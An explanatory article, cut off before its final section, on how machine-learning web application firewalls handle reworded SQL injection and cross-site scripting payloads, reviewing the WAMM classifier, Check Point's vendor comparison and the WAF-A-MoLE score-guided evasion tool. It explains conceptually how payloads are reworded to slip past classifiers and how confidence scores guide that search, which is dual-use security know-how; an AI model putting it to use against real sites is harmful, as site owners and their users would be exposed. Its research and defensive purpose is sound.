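# How well machine-learning web application firewalls withstand reworded attack payloads

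## What a web application firewall does and how its classifier decides

A web application firewall (WAF) is a filter in front of a website that inspects each request and blocks those it flags as attacks. Older WAFs compare requests with hand-written rules. A newer kind uses a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to tell attacks from ordinary traffic. Developers of these classifiers often report block rates above 95%. But an attacker can usually write the same attack in many ways, and a classifier that blocks one wording may let another through. Researchers have tested how often this happens, first with search programs and later with language models.

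### Where the firewall sits, and why

*Web Application Firewall*, by the web security foundation OWASP, describes the firewall as a kind of reverse proxy, a server that receives requests on behalf of another server and passes them on. In that position it can read encrypted HTTPS requests as well as plain HTTP, according to Cisco's *What is a web application firewall (WAF)?* It may be an appliance, a plugin inside the web server or a cloud service. With a cloud service, the site's administrator directs all traffic to the vendor's machines. The firewall passes only the requests it classes as benign to the site's own code, according to *AdvSQLi* (Qu, Ling and colleagues, 2024).

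The firewall examines the headers, cookies, URL parameters and body of each request. It can then block the request, log it, give the visitor a CAPTCHA or forward it (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025, *WAFFLED*). It works only from the request, without seeing the application's source code or the database query that the application will build from the visitor's input.

Two other ways past a firewall do not depend on the classifier making a mistake. First, a request may be too large for the firewall to inspect in full. The firewall of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reads only the first 8 to 64 kilobytes of a request's body, depending on the service, but if it allows the request, it forwards all of it, including the part it did not read. Second, the firewall and the application may parse the same request differently. Akhavani and colleagues used such differences to confirm 1,207 bypasses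 while leaving the payload, the part of the request that carries the attack, unchanged.

The proper way to fix a vulnerable application is to repair its code, but this can take time. OWASP's *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* lists common reasons, such as developers being busy with other projects, the code belonging to a third party, or an outside firm having written it, so that any change requires a new project. In the meantime, a firewall can stop attacks on a known flaw. For example, Qu and colleagues report that Cloudflare and other vendors quickly added detection rules to their firewalls when the log4shell vulnerability emerged. The flaw remains in the code, though, so there may be nothing else to stop a payload that gets past the firewall.

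The strictest kind of firewall rule, an allowlist, specifies which input is valid. If a field should hold a number, the firewall rejects everything except digits, so rewording an attack won't get it through. OWASP considers allowlists practical for a single known flaw but hard to maintain across a large or changing site, because somebody has to define valid input for every field. Most of the firewalls in the experiments on rewording instead try to recognise attacks.

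### SQL injection and cross-site scripting

Applications send queries to databases in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, the database executes a visitor's input as part of a query. *ModSec-AdvLearn* (Floris, Scano and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a login page, where the application pastes the visitor's name and password into a ready-made query and sends the result to the database. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL into the name field can change the query so that the database never checks the password.

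Cross-site scripting (XSS) targets another user's browser. If a site displays visitors' comments without neutralising them, an attacker can submit a script as a comment, and the browser of anyone who reads the comments will run the script as though it belonged to the site.

Both flaws are old and still common. MITRE, the American non-profit that catalogues such flaws, ranks cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) ranks injection, the category that includes both, only fifth, although it accounts for more recorded vulnerabilities than any other category. OWASP rates cross-site scripting as frequent with low impact, and SQL injection as infrequent with high impact.

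### Deciding by rules

The Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free collection of detection rules that OWASP maintains for ModSecurity, an open-source firewall, and for compatible products. Floris and colleagues report that Google Cloud Armor, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare also use it. Each rule contains a pattern that a piece of text either matches or does not. Version 4.0.0 has 319 rules, 62 of them for SQL injection.

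Each matching rule adds points to a request's running total rather than blocking the request by itself. OWASP CRS lists the points in *Anomaly Scoring*: 5 for a critical match, 4 for an error, 3 for a warning and 2 for a notice. Once all the rules for incoming requests have run, the firewall blocks the request if its total reaches a threshold. The default threshold is 5, so one critical match is enough to block a request, but a single notice match is not. Many SQL injection rules overlap, and a real attack can easily collect 15 or 20 points.

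The firewall's operator can raise the threshold, and some vendors do. Cloudflare offers thresholds of 25, 40 and 60 for its version of the rules, with 40 as the default. At the CRS's own point values, a request would have to match eight critical rules to reach 40. The OWASP CRS developers name Cloudflare in their documentation and call such high defaults an improper implementation that will result in bypasses. Knowing that a site uses the CRS is therefore little help in predicting what its firewall will stop.

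A separate setting, the paranoia level (PL), controls how many rules run. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* describes four levels, each containing all the rules of the level below. The rules at PL 1 hardly ever raise a false alarm. Those at PL 4 catch almost every attack, but they flag so much legitimate traffic that an administrator may need many weeks to write exceptions.

Adding rules does not always make a filter better. Floris and colleagues ran ModSecurity at every paranoia level (PL) on a set of generated SQL queries, with the threshold set so that the firewall blocked 1% of the legitimate ones. It stopped 63.85% of the attacks at PL 1, 66.82% at PL 2 and 61.00% at both PL 3 and PL 4. On a second dataset, whose benign requests came from real traffic, the share of attacks stopped fell from 92.80% at PL 1 to 75.71% at PL 4. The additional rules also matched harmless requests, so keeping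 false alarms at 1% required a higher threshold, and more attacks scored below it.

### Deciding by classifier

A classifier replaces the experts' points with weights learned from data. Its developers collect texts labelled "attack" or "benign", and a training procedure adjusts the weights so that the output matches the labels as often as possible. *WAF-A-MoLE* (Demetrio, Valenza and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a tool for evading such classifiers, notes that Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks both include machine-learning detection in their commercial firewalls. Cloudflare also runs a classifier, called WAF Attack Score.

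When a request arrives, the classifier first converts its text into numbers, the features. From the features it computes a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, for how attack-like the request is. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b))

where the x's are the features, and the w's and b are learned numbers. The firewall blocks the request if the score reaches a threshold, often 0.5. The threshold draws a dividing line through the space of possible inputs, the decision boundary, with blocked requests on one side and passed requests on the other.

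A classifier can't use any information that is discarded when a query is converted into features. Demetrio and colleagues compared three kinds of features for SQL. WAF-Brain, a neural network, takes five characters at a time, predicts the sixth, and combines the results over the whole query into one score. A second group of classifiers splits the query into tokens, such as keywords, comparison signs and values, and counts each kind, which discards their order. SQLiGoT, a detector by Kar and colleagues, turns the query into a graph in which the nodes are tokens and the links record which tokens appear near each other, which preserves part of the order.

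Demetrio and colleagues began with 20,000 benign and 20,000 malicious queries. Token counting discarded so much detail that many queries became identical, leaving only 768 benign and 7,963 malicious samples. The graphs that recorded the direction of each link kept more queries distinct, leaving 3,216 benign and 12,659 malicious samples. Queries with identical features receive identical scores, however different their texts. Ignoring differences that don't affect what a query does is useful, but if the discarded detail is what separates an attack from an ordinary query, the classifier can't tell them apart.

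More recent classifiers use learned features. *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection* (Musoke, Badii and Ashlam, 2026) describes a system that passes each query through DistilBERT, a small language model, to produce an embedding of 768 numbers that represent the tokens in their context. Three classifiers turn the embedding into probabilities, and a small neural network combines these into the final score. The system reached 99.81% accuracy on a held-out fifth of a public dataset of 30,919 queries.

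Musoke and colleagues then rewrote the 2,291 malicious test queries in several fixed ways. Randomising capitals or replacing spaces with tabs made no difference, because this version of DistilBERT ignores case and its tokeniser treats all whitespace alike. Inserting comments, which a database skips, lowered the block rate from 99.74% to 96.38%, raising the number of missed attacks from 6 to about 83. The researchers did not search for the wording most likely to evade their classifier, so a persistent attacker could well get more through.

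### One meaning, many texts

A harmless pair of queries shows why rewording is so easy:

```
SELECT name FROM products WHERE price > 10
SELECT name FROM products WHERE 10 < price
```

The first query selects products with a price above 10 and the second selects products where 10 is below the price, so the database returns the same list for both. Someone could also write the keywords in lowercase, replace 10 with 5 + 5, or split the query across two lines. Each independent choice like these doubles the number of ways to write the query, so ten choices give 1,024 versions that all return the same list.

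Whether a classifier can distinguish the second query from the first depends on its features. The character sequence changes, but the token counts stay the same if the tokeniser groups all comparison signs together. A graph with directed links changes because the price now follows the sign instead of preceding it, while a graph with undirected links may not change.

The database, meanwhile, parses the query and acts on what it means, and a browser does the same with a script. The firewall has only the text, and this gap makes evasion possible. Qu and colleagues state the attacker's goal formally. Let f be the detector, with output 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, and let x be a payload that it catches. The attacker wants a reformulated payload x′, with changed text and the same effect, such that

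f(x) = 1, f(x′) = 0 and Sem(x′) = Sem(x)

where Sem stands for what the payload does. Rule-based firewalls have the same weakness. In an example from Floris and colleagues, a single added space takes a payload outside the pattern of a CRS rule that would otherwise match it.

A firewall can narrow the gap by normalising text before scoring it, such as by converting it to lowercase. Each step removes only one kind of variation, and someone has to have thought of it first. Working out what a payload would do is much harder because it requires knowledge of the database's SQL dialect and the query around the payload, which a general-purpose filter in front of the site normally lacks.

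The attacker's reworded payload must also still work. Qu and colleagues criticise earlier tools that changed payloads by simple string replacement, because this sometimes broke the attack. Testers can find out whether a payload still works with an execution check, which runs it in an isolated database or browser.

### Measuring the result

The block rate, also called the detection rate or recall, is the share of attack payloads in a test that the firewall stops. The bypass rate is the share it lets through. This can include payloads that would not work, so the bypass rate can overstate the danger if nobody has checked whether the payloads execute. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the firewall blocks.

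A block rate means little without the false positive rate. One of the token-counting classifiers that Demetrio and colleagues trained, a simple naive Bayes model, blocked 98.71% of the attacks in a test with 8,000 benign and 8,000 malicious queries. Its overall accuracy was 50.16%, which implies that it also blocked about 98% of the benign queries. Lowering the threshold makes any classifier block more attacks and more legitimate requests, and raising it has the opposite effect. Even a false positive rate of 1%, a common reference point in research, would mean blocking 10,000 of every million legitimate requests.

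Results also depend on what the tester can observe. With score access, the tester sees the confidence score for each request. If a change of wording lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.91, the firewall still classifies the payload as an attack, but the tester knows that the change helped and can keep rewording from there. WAF-A-MoLE depends on this kind of feedback. An adaptive test chooses each new payload based on how the firewall treated earlier ones, and score access makes such a test far easier to run.

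With decision-only access, the tester sees only whether the firewall blocked or passed the request. A payload that nearly gets through receives the same response as one that comes nowhere close, so even after many failures the tester may not be able to tell which changes were worth keeping. Most cloud firewalls reveal only this decision to outsiders, according to Qu and colleagues, who had to read it from the HTTP status code.

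## What a 99% block rate measures: the WAMM classifier

WAMM (Web Attack Multi-classification Model) sorts web requests into normal traffic and several types of attack. Osama, Elebiary and colleagues, mostly from the Egyptian security company Cyshield, built it. Their paper, *Enhanced Web Payload Classification Using WAMM* (2025), reported 99.59% accuracy and block rates of 96% to 100% for each type of attack tested. The CRS blocked only about 30% of the same attacks.

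### How the team built its data

Osama and colleagues started with SR-BH 2020, a public collection of about 908,000 requests. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *SR-BH 2020*, the requests come from twelve days of traffic to a single WordPress site set up as a honeypot to attract attackers. ModSecurity, running the CRS, labelled the requests, many of them wrongly. The researchers gave all 525,195 requests labelled normal to Qwen3-8B, a small language model, which classified 48,522 of them as attacks. Penetration testing experts then checked more than 300 requests from various classes and agreed with the model's classification of all of them.

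Next, the team added new attacks. Cyshield's *Augmenting SR-BH 2020* (2026) describes the procedure. The team removed near-duplicates from the normal requests, which left about 7,000. It then inserted payloads into these requests with Burp Suite, a commercial vulnerability scanner, running a separate scan for each type of attack. Many of the resulting requests only probed for a weakness. The team used a language model, Qwen3-8B, only to filter the requests, and kept those the model confidently classified as attacks.

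Filtering the data raised the best classifier's accuracy from 95.09% to 99.59%. Removing mere probes is defensible, but the filter probably also removed some of the attacks that are hardest to tell from normal traffic.

### Accuracy and block rate

Osama and colleagues trained four models on 80% of the requests and tested them on the other 20%. One was XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs were weighted counts of characters and character pairs, plus hand-designed features such as payload length. The others were BiLSTM, a neural network that reads the characters in both directions; CNN-BiLSTM, which adds a layer that detects short patterns; and DistilBERT. XGBoost's accuracy was 99.59%, while the other three scored between 96.64% and 97.56%. XGBoost took 0.05 milliseconds per request, making it about 300 times faster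 than DistilBERT.

Accuracy is the share of all requests, legitimate ones included, that the classifier labels correctly. In a test with 990 legitimate requests and 10 attacks, a classifier that labels everything legitimate has 99% accuracy and a block rate of zero. Cyshield's *Why High Accuracy Can Still Mean Bad Security* (2026) makes this point about WAMM's headline figure. It also notes that XGBoost's macro F1 score was only 86.07%. This score accounts for missed attacks and false alarms in each class and averages the classes equally, so a rare attack type counts as much as a common one. Some of the errors that lower the score may not matter to a firewall, which blocks an SQL injection even if the classifier labels it a command injection.

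The block rates come from a separate comparison with the CRS on the 42,230 attacks in the test set. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Attack type | Attacks in test | CRS block rate | WAMM block rate | Missed by WAMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 29,217 | 32.35% | 99.96% | 12 |
| OS command injection | 7,223 | 13.66% | 99.97% | 2 |
| Path traversal | 3,544 | 42.83% | 98.00% | 71 |
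| Cross-site scripting | 579 | 13.3% | 99.48% | 3 |
| Server-side request forgery | 529 | 38.56% | 99.81% | 1 |
| Command injection | 519 | 43.16% | 100% | 0 |
| Template injection | 379 | 22.43% | 100% | 0 |
| Code injection | 240 | 67.5% | 96.25% | 9 |

WAMM missed 98 attacks, for an overall block rate of 99.77%. SQL injection dominates that average because it makes up 69% of the test. About one SQL injection in 2,400 got through, compared with one code injection in 27. An attacker who can use either type has no reason to use them in the same proportions as the test set.

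The comparison with the CRS is hard to interpret. Osama and colleagues do not report the CRS's paranoia level or either firewall's false positive rate in this comparison, so WAMM may block more attacks partly because it was set more strictly. The data may also disadvantage the CRS, because its rules helped to label the original dataset. The attacks that Qwen3-8B later found among the "normal" requests were therefore largely ones the CRS had missed, and any of these in the test set would lower its block rate.

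### Shared templates and sources

Osama and colleagues call their test data unseen, meaning that the exact requests were not in the training data. But the same scanner produced the attacks in both the training and test data, from the same 7,000 or so requests. If a training set contains `SELECT name FROM products WHERE price > 10` and the test set contains the same query with 11 in place of 10, the second query is unseen, but a classifier that has learned the first will easily classify it.

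Duplicates can inflate scores in the same way. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) reports this problem in a widely used benchmark for models that look for passwords and keys left in program code. To address it, *PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset of phishing websites, leaves out every test page that was too similar to a training page. WAMM's developers removed near-duplicates before they ran the scans, so that step could not remove any among the attacks the scans produced.

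A classifier may even succeed without using the payload. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) reports an extreme case in the data behind Check Point's comparison of commercial firewalls, *WAF Comparison Project 2026* (2026). The test tool placed every payload in the same simple request. A classifier given only the request's outer form, such as its address and parameter names, separated attacks from legitimate traffic perfectly. When the researchers moved the payloads into real requests, the same classifier did no better than chance.

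They then measured how much detectors depend on having seen similar attacks by training them with and without examples of path traversal, an attack that tries to reach files outside the folder a site makes public. The detectors flagged suspicious requests for a slower second check, with a threshold set to flag 5% of legitimate traffic. ModernBERT, a small language model, flagged 99.8% of the path traversal attacks when trained with such examples, but only 55.4% of the same attacks when trained without them. A simpler model that used short character sequences, somewhat like WAMM's XGBoost, fell from 97.3% to 2.1%.

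Leaving a whole attack type out of training is a harsher test than rewording a known attack, and the drop in detection varied. ModernBERT still flagged over 95% of four other attack types when they were left out of its training. Changing the source of the data can be just as damaging. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), an XGBoost model trained on network traffic from one dataset detected only 23.5% of the attacks in another, although the two datasets shared features and attack types.

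### A fixed test and a persistent attacker

WAMM's test used a fixed set of payloads, chosen without regard to what the classifier blocked. Burp Suite generated the new attacks, Qwen3-8B filtered them, and the team set aside a fifth of the data for testing. An adaptive test, which changes payloads in response to the classifier, can give very different results. For example, WAF-A-MoLE evaded classifiers that had scored above 95% on fixed tests.

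Even without adapting, an attacker can try more than once. Suppose that a firewall blocks 99% of the variants of an attack and that the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of n variants passes is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63% for 100 tries and 99.3% for 500. At WAMM's overall block rate of 99.77%, the chances would be about 21% and 69%.

Real attempts are not independent, because variants of the same attack share features. If a firewall blocks 99 of 100 attacks in every wording and passes the other in every wording, its block rate is 99%. An attacker rewording one of the 99 would still fail after 500 tries, while an attacker using the other would succeed on the first. Dependence between attempts helps the defender when every variant keeps a feature that the classifier recognises, but it helps the attacker when variants similar to a successful one also tend to pass, or when the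 confidence score shows which changes are worth keeping.

Kisielewicz and colleagues' results show both effects. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a request is an attack. In their fixed test, Jev flagged at least 97.6% of every attack type. The researchers then ran a search that used Jev's probabilities to guide how it reworded 100 attacks. Within 300 queries per attack, the search got 43% of them past Jev, far more than the fixed test would suggest. But that is still well below the roughly 95% that would have got through if every query had been an independent try with even a 1% chance of success.

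Some of those successes were partly luck, because Jev doesn't always give the same answer to the same request. When the researchers resubmitted the successful requests, Jev flagged them in 60% of its answers. Clef, a similar model from Cloudflare, answers consistently. The search got 26% of attacks past Clef within 150 queries, and those attacks still passed when resubmitted. A firewall with a conventional classifier also scores the same request the same way each time, so an attacker can reuse a bypass until someone changes the firewall.

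### Why not tighten the threshold?

Lowering the threshold would stop more of these variants, at the cost of more false positives. Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a site that receives a million legitimate requests will wrongly block

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

of them. Some may be logins or payments. If the same traffic contains 100 attacks and the firewall stops 99, about 91% of everything it blocks is legitimate.

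A false positive rate as low as 0.1% is also difficult to reach without missing attacks. Kisielewicz and colleagues ran a recent version of the CRS at paranoia level 1 with different thresholds. It caught 81% of SQL injections when the threshold was set to flag 5% of legitimate requests, but only 47% when it was set to flag 0.1%.

Check Point's comparison shows the same trade-off in commercial products. The company sent 74,284 malicious payloads and 1,040,242 legitimate requests to each firewall in December 2025. Check Point's *WAF Security Test Results 2026* refers to 14 vendors, but the list in open-appsec's *Best WAF Solutions in 2026* has 14 configurations from about ten vendors, one of them with results from an earlier year. Some of the results were:

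| Firewall and setting | Block rate | False positive rate | Wrongful blocks per million legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point CloudGuard, critical | 99.47% | 0.563% | 5,630 |
| F5 NGINX App Protect, strict | 97.91% | 25.4% | 254,000 |
| Microsoft Azure | 97.54% | 54.41% | 544,120 |
| ModSecurity with CRS 4.20 | 92.26% | 18.64% | 186,380 |
| F5 NGINX App Protect, default | 91.01% | 2.87% | 28,680 |
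| Cloudflare | 63.46% | 0.06% | 600 |

Switching the F5 firewall from its default to its strict setting stopped another 7% of the attacks, but it also increased the number of legitimate requests it blocked almost ninefold.

Check Point designed the test and sells CloudGuard, the machine-learning firewall that scored best. It ran the products without tuning, although operators normally write exceptions to reduce false alarms. The company wrote in its summary that CloudGuard had the lowest false positive rate, but Cloudflare's was lower. It did publish its data and test tool, so others can repeat the test.

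The payloads came from a public collection assembled for testing firewall rules, and any vendor could have used them in development. They were fixed in advance, as in WAMM's test. ModSecurity with the CRS blocked 92% of them, about three times the share it blocked in the WAMM comparison. The two tests may have used different CRS settings as well as different payloads, so the gap can't be attributed to either alone.

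## Searching with the classifier's score: WAF-A-MoLE

Tests that reword payloads in response to a machine-learning firewall largely go back to WAF-A-MoLE, a free program that Demetrio and colleagues presented in 2020. It targets classifiers and uses their confidence scores to decide what to try next, whereas earlier tools searched for payloads that get past rule-based firewalls. Other researchers have since reused its list of payload changes or used it as a baseline, and Floris and colleagues used its output to train a more robust classifier.

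### Minimising the score

Demetrio and colleagues treat evasion as a minimisation problem. Let f(x) be the score that the classifier gives a text x, from 0 for benign to 1 for an attack. The attacker looks for

x* = arg min f(x), over all texts x that satisfy C(x)

where C(x) stands for the constraints on the search. Here the constraint is that x must have the same effect as the original payload, so x* is the lowest-scoring text that still carries out the attack. In practice the attacker doesn't need the lowest score. Any text that scores at or below the firewall's threshold will pass, so the search can stop at the first one it finds.

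WAF-A-MoLE searches by trial and error, using a technique called mutational fuzzing, which makes random changes to an input and continues with the versions that come closest to the desired result. With an image classifier, an attacker who knows the model's internals can instead calculate which tiny adjustment to each pixel lowers the score most. This doesn't carry over to SQL, because a query can't be changed by such tiny amounts and most changes to its characters would break it. An outside tester also doesn't know the model's internals.

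The team's companion paper on the software illustrates the idea with a toy classifier. It counts the quotation marks, equals signs and single spaces in a text, multiplies the count by three and divides by the total number of characters, with a maximum score of 1. It blocks anything that scores above 0.5. Here are two harmless queries to try it on:

```
SELECT name FROM products WHERE price = 10
SELECT name FROM products WHERE price = 10/*catalogue*/
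```

Eight of the 42 characters in the first query are spaces or equals signs, so its score is 3 × 8 / 42, or about 0.57, and the toy classifier blocks it. The second query returns the same list, but its added comment brings it to 55 characters, so its score is 3 × 8 / 55, or about 0.44, and it passes.

### How the search proceeds

WAF-A-MoLE can change a query in seven ways. It can vary the capitalisation of keywords, replace one kind of whitespace with another, insert comments, rewrite existing comments, write numbers in a different form, swap an operator for an equivalent one, or add a condition that leaves the query's logic unchanged.

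The program begins with a payload that the classifier blocks. In each round it randomly creates several reworded versions, gets the classifier's score for each, and discards those that don't score lower than the payload they came from. The rest go into a queue sorted by score, and the next round starts from the lowest. Older payloads stay available, so if rewording the current best doesn't lower the score, the program can return to an earlier one and try other changes. It stops when a payload's score falls to the threshold or when it runs out of time or rounds.

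A short search with invented scores and a threshold of 0.5 might go like this:

| Round | Starting payload | New versions and scores | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (0.98) | B 0.95, C 0.91, D 0.99 | B, C |
| 2 | C (0.91) | E 0.94, F 0.92, G 0.96 | none |
| 3 | B (0.95) | H 0.84, I 0.97, J 0.93 | H, J |
| 4 | H (0.84) | K 0.47, L 0.80, M 0.86 | K passes |

After the first round, C has a lower score than B, but all three changes to C raise the score. A program that had kept only the best payload would be stuck there. Going back to B leads to H and then K, which the firewall lets through. A tester who could see only whether the firewall blocked each payload would not have known that B or H was an improvement.

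Discarding every version that scores higher than its parent saves memory, but the program then can't reach a payload if the only route to it goes through a higher score. Demetrio and colleagues acknowledge that a search could stall for this reason, although in their experiments it always found a route.

### The nine classifiers

Demetrio and colleagues tested the program on nine classifiers, which between them use the three kinds of features described earlier: characters, token counts and token graphs.

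WAF-Brain, an open-source project from the Spanish bank BBVA, is a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one element at a time and carries information forward. It computes its score by averaging its character-prediction errors over the whole query. Demetrio and colleagues contradict themselves on how these errors indicate an attack. They describe a correct prediction as a sign of a malicious query, but then say that WAF-Brain flags a query when the average error is high. WAF-Brain's developers had not specified a threshold, so Demetrio and colleagues used 0.5.

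Four classifiers work from token counts. Naive Bayes treats each count as if it were independent of the others. The random forest takes a vote among 25 decision trees. The other two are support vector machines (SVMs), which separate attacks from benign queries using the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The linear SVM's boundary is flat, while the Gaussian SVM's can be curved.

The remaining four are versions of SQLiGoT, which classifies its token graphs with a Gaussian SVM. Two use directed links and two use undirected ones. In the "proportional" versions, a link's weight depends on the distance between its two tokens, while the "unproportional" versions give the same weight to all tokens within a short stretch of the query.

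The team found no public collection of benign SQL queries, so it generated its own. A program built them from a small grammar covering four kinds of SQL statement and filled in values such as countries and people's names. The attacks came from sqlmap and OWASP ZAP, two tools for testing website security. According to Floris and colleagues, the full dataset contains 345,199 benign and 393,629 malicious queries.

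The table shows how the classifiers performed on 8,000 benign and 8,000 malicious queries before any rewording. The false positive rates are calculated from the other published figures. The last column, from the companion paper, shows how many rounds WAF-A-MoLE needed to evade each classifier.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Block rate | False positive rate | Rounds to evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAF-Brain | 98.27% | 96.73% | 0.2% | 7 |
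| Token counts, naive Bayes | 50.16% | 98.71% | 98.4% | 46 |
| Token counts, random forest | 98.33% | 98.33% | unclear | 2 |
| Token counts, linear SVM | 98.75% | 98.76% | unclear | 24 |
| Token counts, Gaussian SVM | 97.82% | 97.82% | unclear | 3 |
| SQLiGoT, directed, proportional | 90.61% | 97.30% | 16.1% | not given |
| SQLiGoT, directed, unproportional | 90.52% | 97.12% | 16.1% | not given |
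| SQLiGoT, undirected, proportional | 96.38% | 97.31% | 4.5% | 134 |
| SQLiGoT, undirected, unproportional | 96.25% | 97.05% | 4.5% | 290 |

ModSecurity blocked between 86.10% and 96.46% of the same attacks, depending on its paranoia level, and every classifier blocked more.

Three rows have no false positive rate because the published figures for those models can't all be right. According to the paper, the random forest and both SVMs never flagged a benign query. If so, the random forest's accuracy in a test with equal numbers of benign and malicious queries would be about 99.2%, halfway between its block rate and 100%. The reported accuracy instead equals the block rate, as it would in a test that contained only attacks. When the models were checked during training on a mixture of benign and malicious queries, average accuracy was 87.3% for the random forest and 80.5% for the linear SVM.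 The three block rates may well be correct, but they are weak evidence that these models can tell attacks from ordinary queries.

### One guided run against a hundred random ones

For the evasion test, Demetrio and colleagues started from one short textbook SQL injection that all nine classifiers scored at 100%. To test whether the scores helped, they also ran a version of the program that applied the same changes without consulting the classifier. They ran this unguided version 100 times against each classifier and compared its best result with that of a single guided run.

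The guided search evaded all nine classifiers. The scores from WAF-Brain and the token-counting models fell quickly, in some cases within a few rounds. The SQLiGoT models took far longer to evade. During the first ten seconds of the search, the score stayed above 95% for one of the two undirected versions and above 99.999% for the other. According to the program's documentation, evading some versions may take hours. Random changes failed against all four SQLiGoT models, even with 100 attempts.

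A guided search can succeed where so many random attempts fail because it can build on each helpful change. Suppose, for example, that evading a classifier takes ten changes in a row, and that only one of the seven kinds of change helps at each step. A random sequence of ten changes gets every step right about once in 7¹⁰, or 282 million, attempts. A search that can tell from the score whether each change helped needs about seven tries per step, or 70 in total.

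Even very small differences in the score can guide the search. The undirected, proportional version of SQLiGoT still scored the payload above 99.999% after ten seconds, yet the search went on to evade it in 134 rounds. If the classifier had reported only whole percentages, those early versions of the payload would all have scored 100%, and the program could not have detected which changes were helping.

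The comparison may somewhat overstate the guided search's advantage. The main paper describes the guided result as a single run, but the companion paper reports that the team ran the program several times and selected the run that needed the fewest rounds, so the round counts in the table are best cases. The classifier also scored several payloads in each round, so the number of queries was higher than the number of rounds. Still, choosing the best of several runs can't by itself explain the result for SQLiGoT, where the random version had 100 attempts and failed.

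### Why some classifiers held out longer

Demetrio and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the features. WAF-Brain works with short blocks of fixed length, and the changes can make a payload much longer than the network handles well. Averaging over the whole query probably makes this worse, because harmless padding counts as much towards the score as the attack.

The token-counting models have a different weakness. Their counts for benign and malicious queries overlap, so a few extra tokens can give an attack counts that the classifier associates with ordinary queries. SQLiGoT distinguishes more kinds of token, so fewer queries have identical features. Its features are also partly redundant because pairs of them describe the same token, so changing one feature may leave enough evidence of the attack in the others.

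Preserving more detail isn't always better, though. The most resilient classifier was the undirected, unproportional version of SQLiGoT, which ignores both the order of the tokens and the exact distance between them. If an attacker inserts something between two tokens, the link between them stays the same as long as they remain within the same short stretch. This version ignores detail that an attacker can easily alter but, unlike the token-counting models, keeps the information about which tokens occur together.

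The paper's other explanation is the smoothness of the decision boundary. Regularisation, which penalises a model during training for fitting its examples too closely, makes the boundary smoother. Without it, the boundary may have small pockets where one version of an attack passes although almost identical versions are blocked. A smoother boundary has fewer of these pockets, so an attacker has to change the payload more.

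Smoothness can't account for the whole difference, because the team regularised all the models it trained. The token-counting Gaussian SVM and SQLiGoT use the same learning method and differ mainly in their features, yet WAF-A-MoLE evaded the token-counting SVM in 3 rounds and needed 134 and 290 rounds to evade the two undirected versions of SQLiGoT. But SQLiGoT also had a false positive rate of at least 4.5%, which would be far too high for most websites.

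### How far the result reaches

Each of the nine classifiers failed to detect at least one reworded attack in the experiment. The results don't establish how often rewording works, because the experiment used a single starting payload and reported only a graph of falling scores for each classifier.

Qu and colleagues later ran WAF-A-MoLE on many more attacks, drawn from two public datasets, with a limit of ten rounds per attack. They tested WAF-Brain and two neural networks they trained themselves: a CNN, which detects short patterns, and an LSTM, a recurrent network with a longer memory. They set each threshold to give a false positive rate of 1%. Each cell has one figure for each dataset.

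| Classifier | Attacks missed before rewording | Caught attacks that evaded after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| WAF-Brain | 31.3% and 62.5% | 100% and 99.93% |
| CNN | 0.1% and 0.1% | 9.34% and 25.16% |
| LSTM | 0.1% and 0.0% | 10.18% and 36.50% |

WAF-A-MoLE got almost everything past WAF-Brain, but only a minority of attacks past the other two networks. It was limited to ten rounds, which is tight for a program that had needed 134 and 290 rounds against some versions of SQLiGoT. Doubling the limit raised the share of attacks that got past the LSTM on the second dataset to 49.53%, and the other CNN and LSTM rates rose by less than five percentage points. A classifier can thus be vulnerable to one attack and still stop most reworded attacks from a program limited to a few rounds.

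WAF-Brain's results also show how much the original test depended on its data. At the 0.5 threshold that Demetrio and colleagues had used, WAF-Brain missed 76.7% of the unaltered attacks in the first of the two public datasets, compared with only 3.27% in the original test. It is therefore an easy target, and its results are weak evidence about stronger classifiers. *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (2026) describes WAF-Brain as a research prototype and reports that a generator in the study got 92.49% of its payloads past it.

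Qu and colleagues chose not to use the WAF-A-MoLE dataset because it consists of complete SQL queries, which a firewall in front of a website never receives. The benign inputs it has to recognise are the names, numbers and search terms that visitors enter, which look quite different from the dataset's generated queries. Demetrio and colleagues themselves call for new experiments on real-world data.

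Some of the reworded payloads may not have worked. The seven kinds of change are supposed to preserve a payload's effect, but WAF-A-MoLE makes them by finding and replacing text. According to the companion paper, one of its operator swaps is valid only in certain cases, such as comparisons between whole numbers. Qu and colleagues found that the program also sometimes replaces letters that spell an operator inside a longer keyword, such as the OR in ORDER, which breaks the query.

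To measure how often rewording breaks an attack, they started from 100 working attacks, generated about 10,000 reworded payloads and ran them against deliberately vulnerable websites with real databases. After four rounds of changes, half of the payloads no longer worked. The search does not filter out broken payloads because it uses only the classifier's score, and a broken payload can score as low as a working one. The evasion rates in the table may therefore include payloads that would have done no harm.

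Demetrio and colleagues also did not test hybrid firewalls, which combine a classifier with rules and were already becoming more common. A change that lowers the classifier's score can also trigger one of a hybrid's rules. Inserting a comment, for example, may trigger a CRS rule that is enough by itself to block the request at the default threshold. The team has since extended its program with an eighth kind of change, several more classifiers, and support for ModSecurity with the CRS.

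WAF-A-MoLE also needs the classifier's confidence score, which most commercial firewalls don't show to outsiders. The companion paper names commercial products as the next target, but says that testing them would probably require agreements with the vendors. The original program is therefore more useful to a developer checking a classifier before release than to someone attacking a website from outside.

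## Searching with only "blocked" or "passed": AdvSQLi and its predecessors

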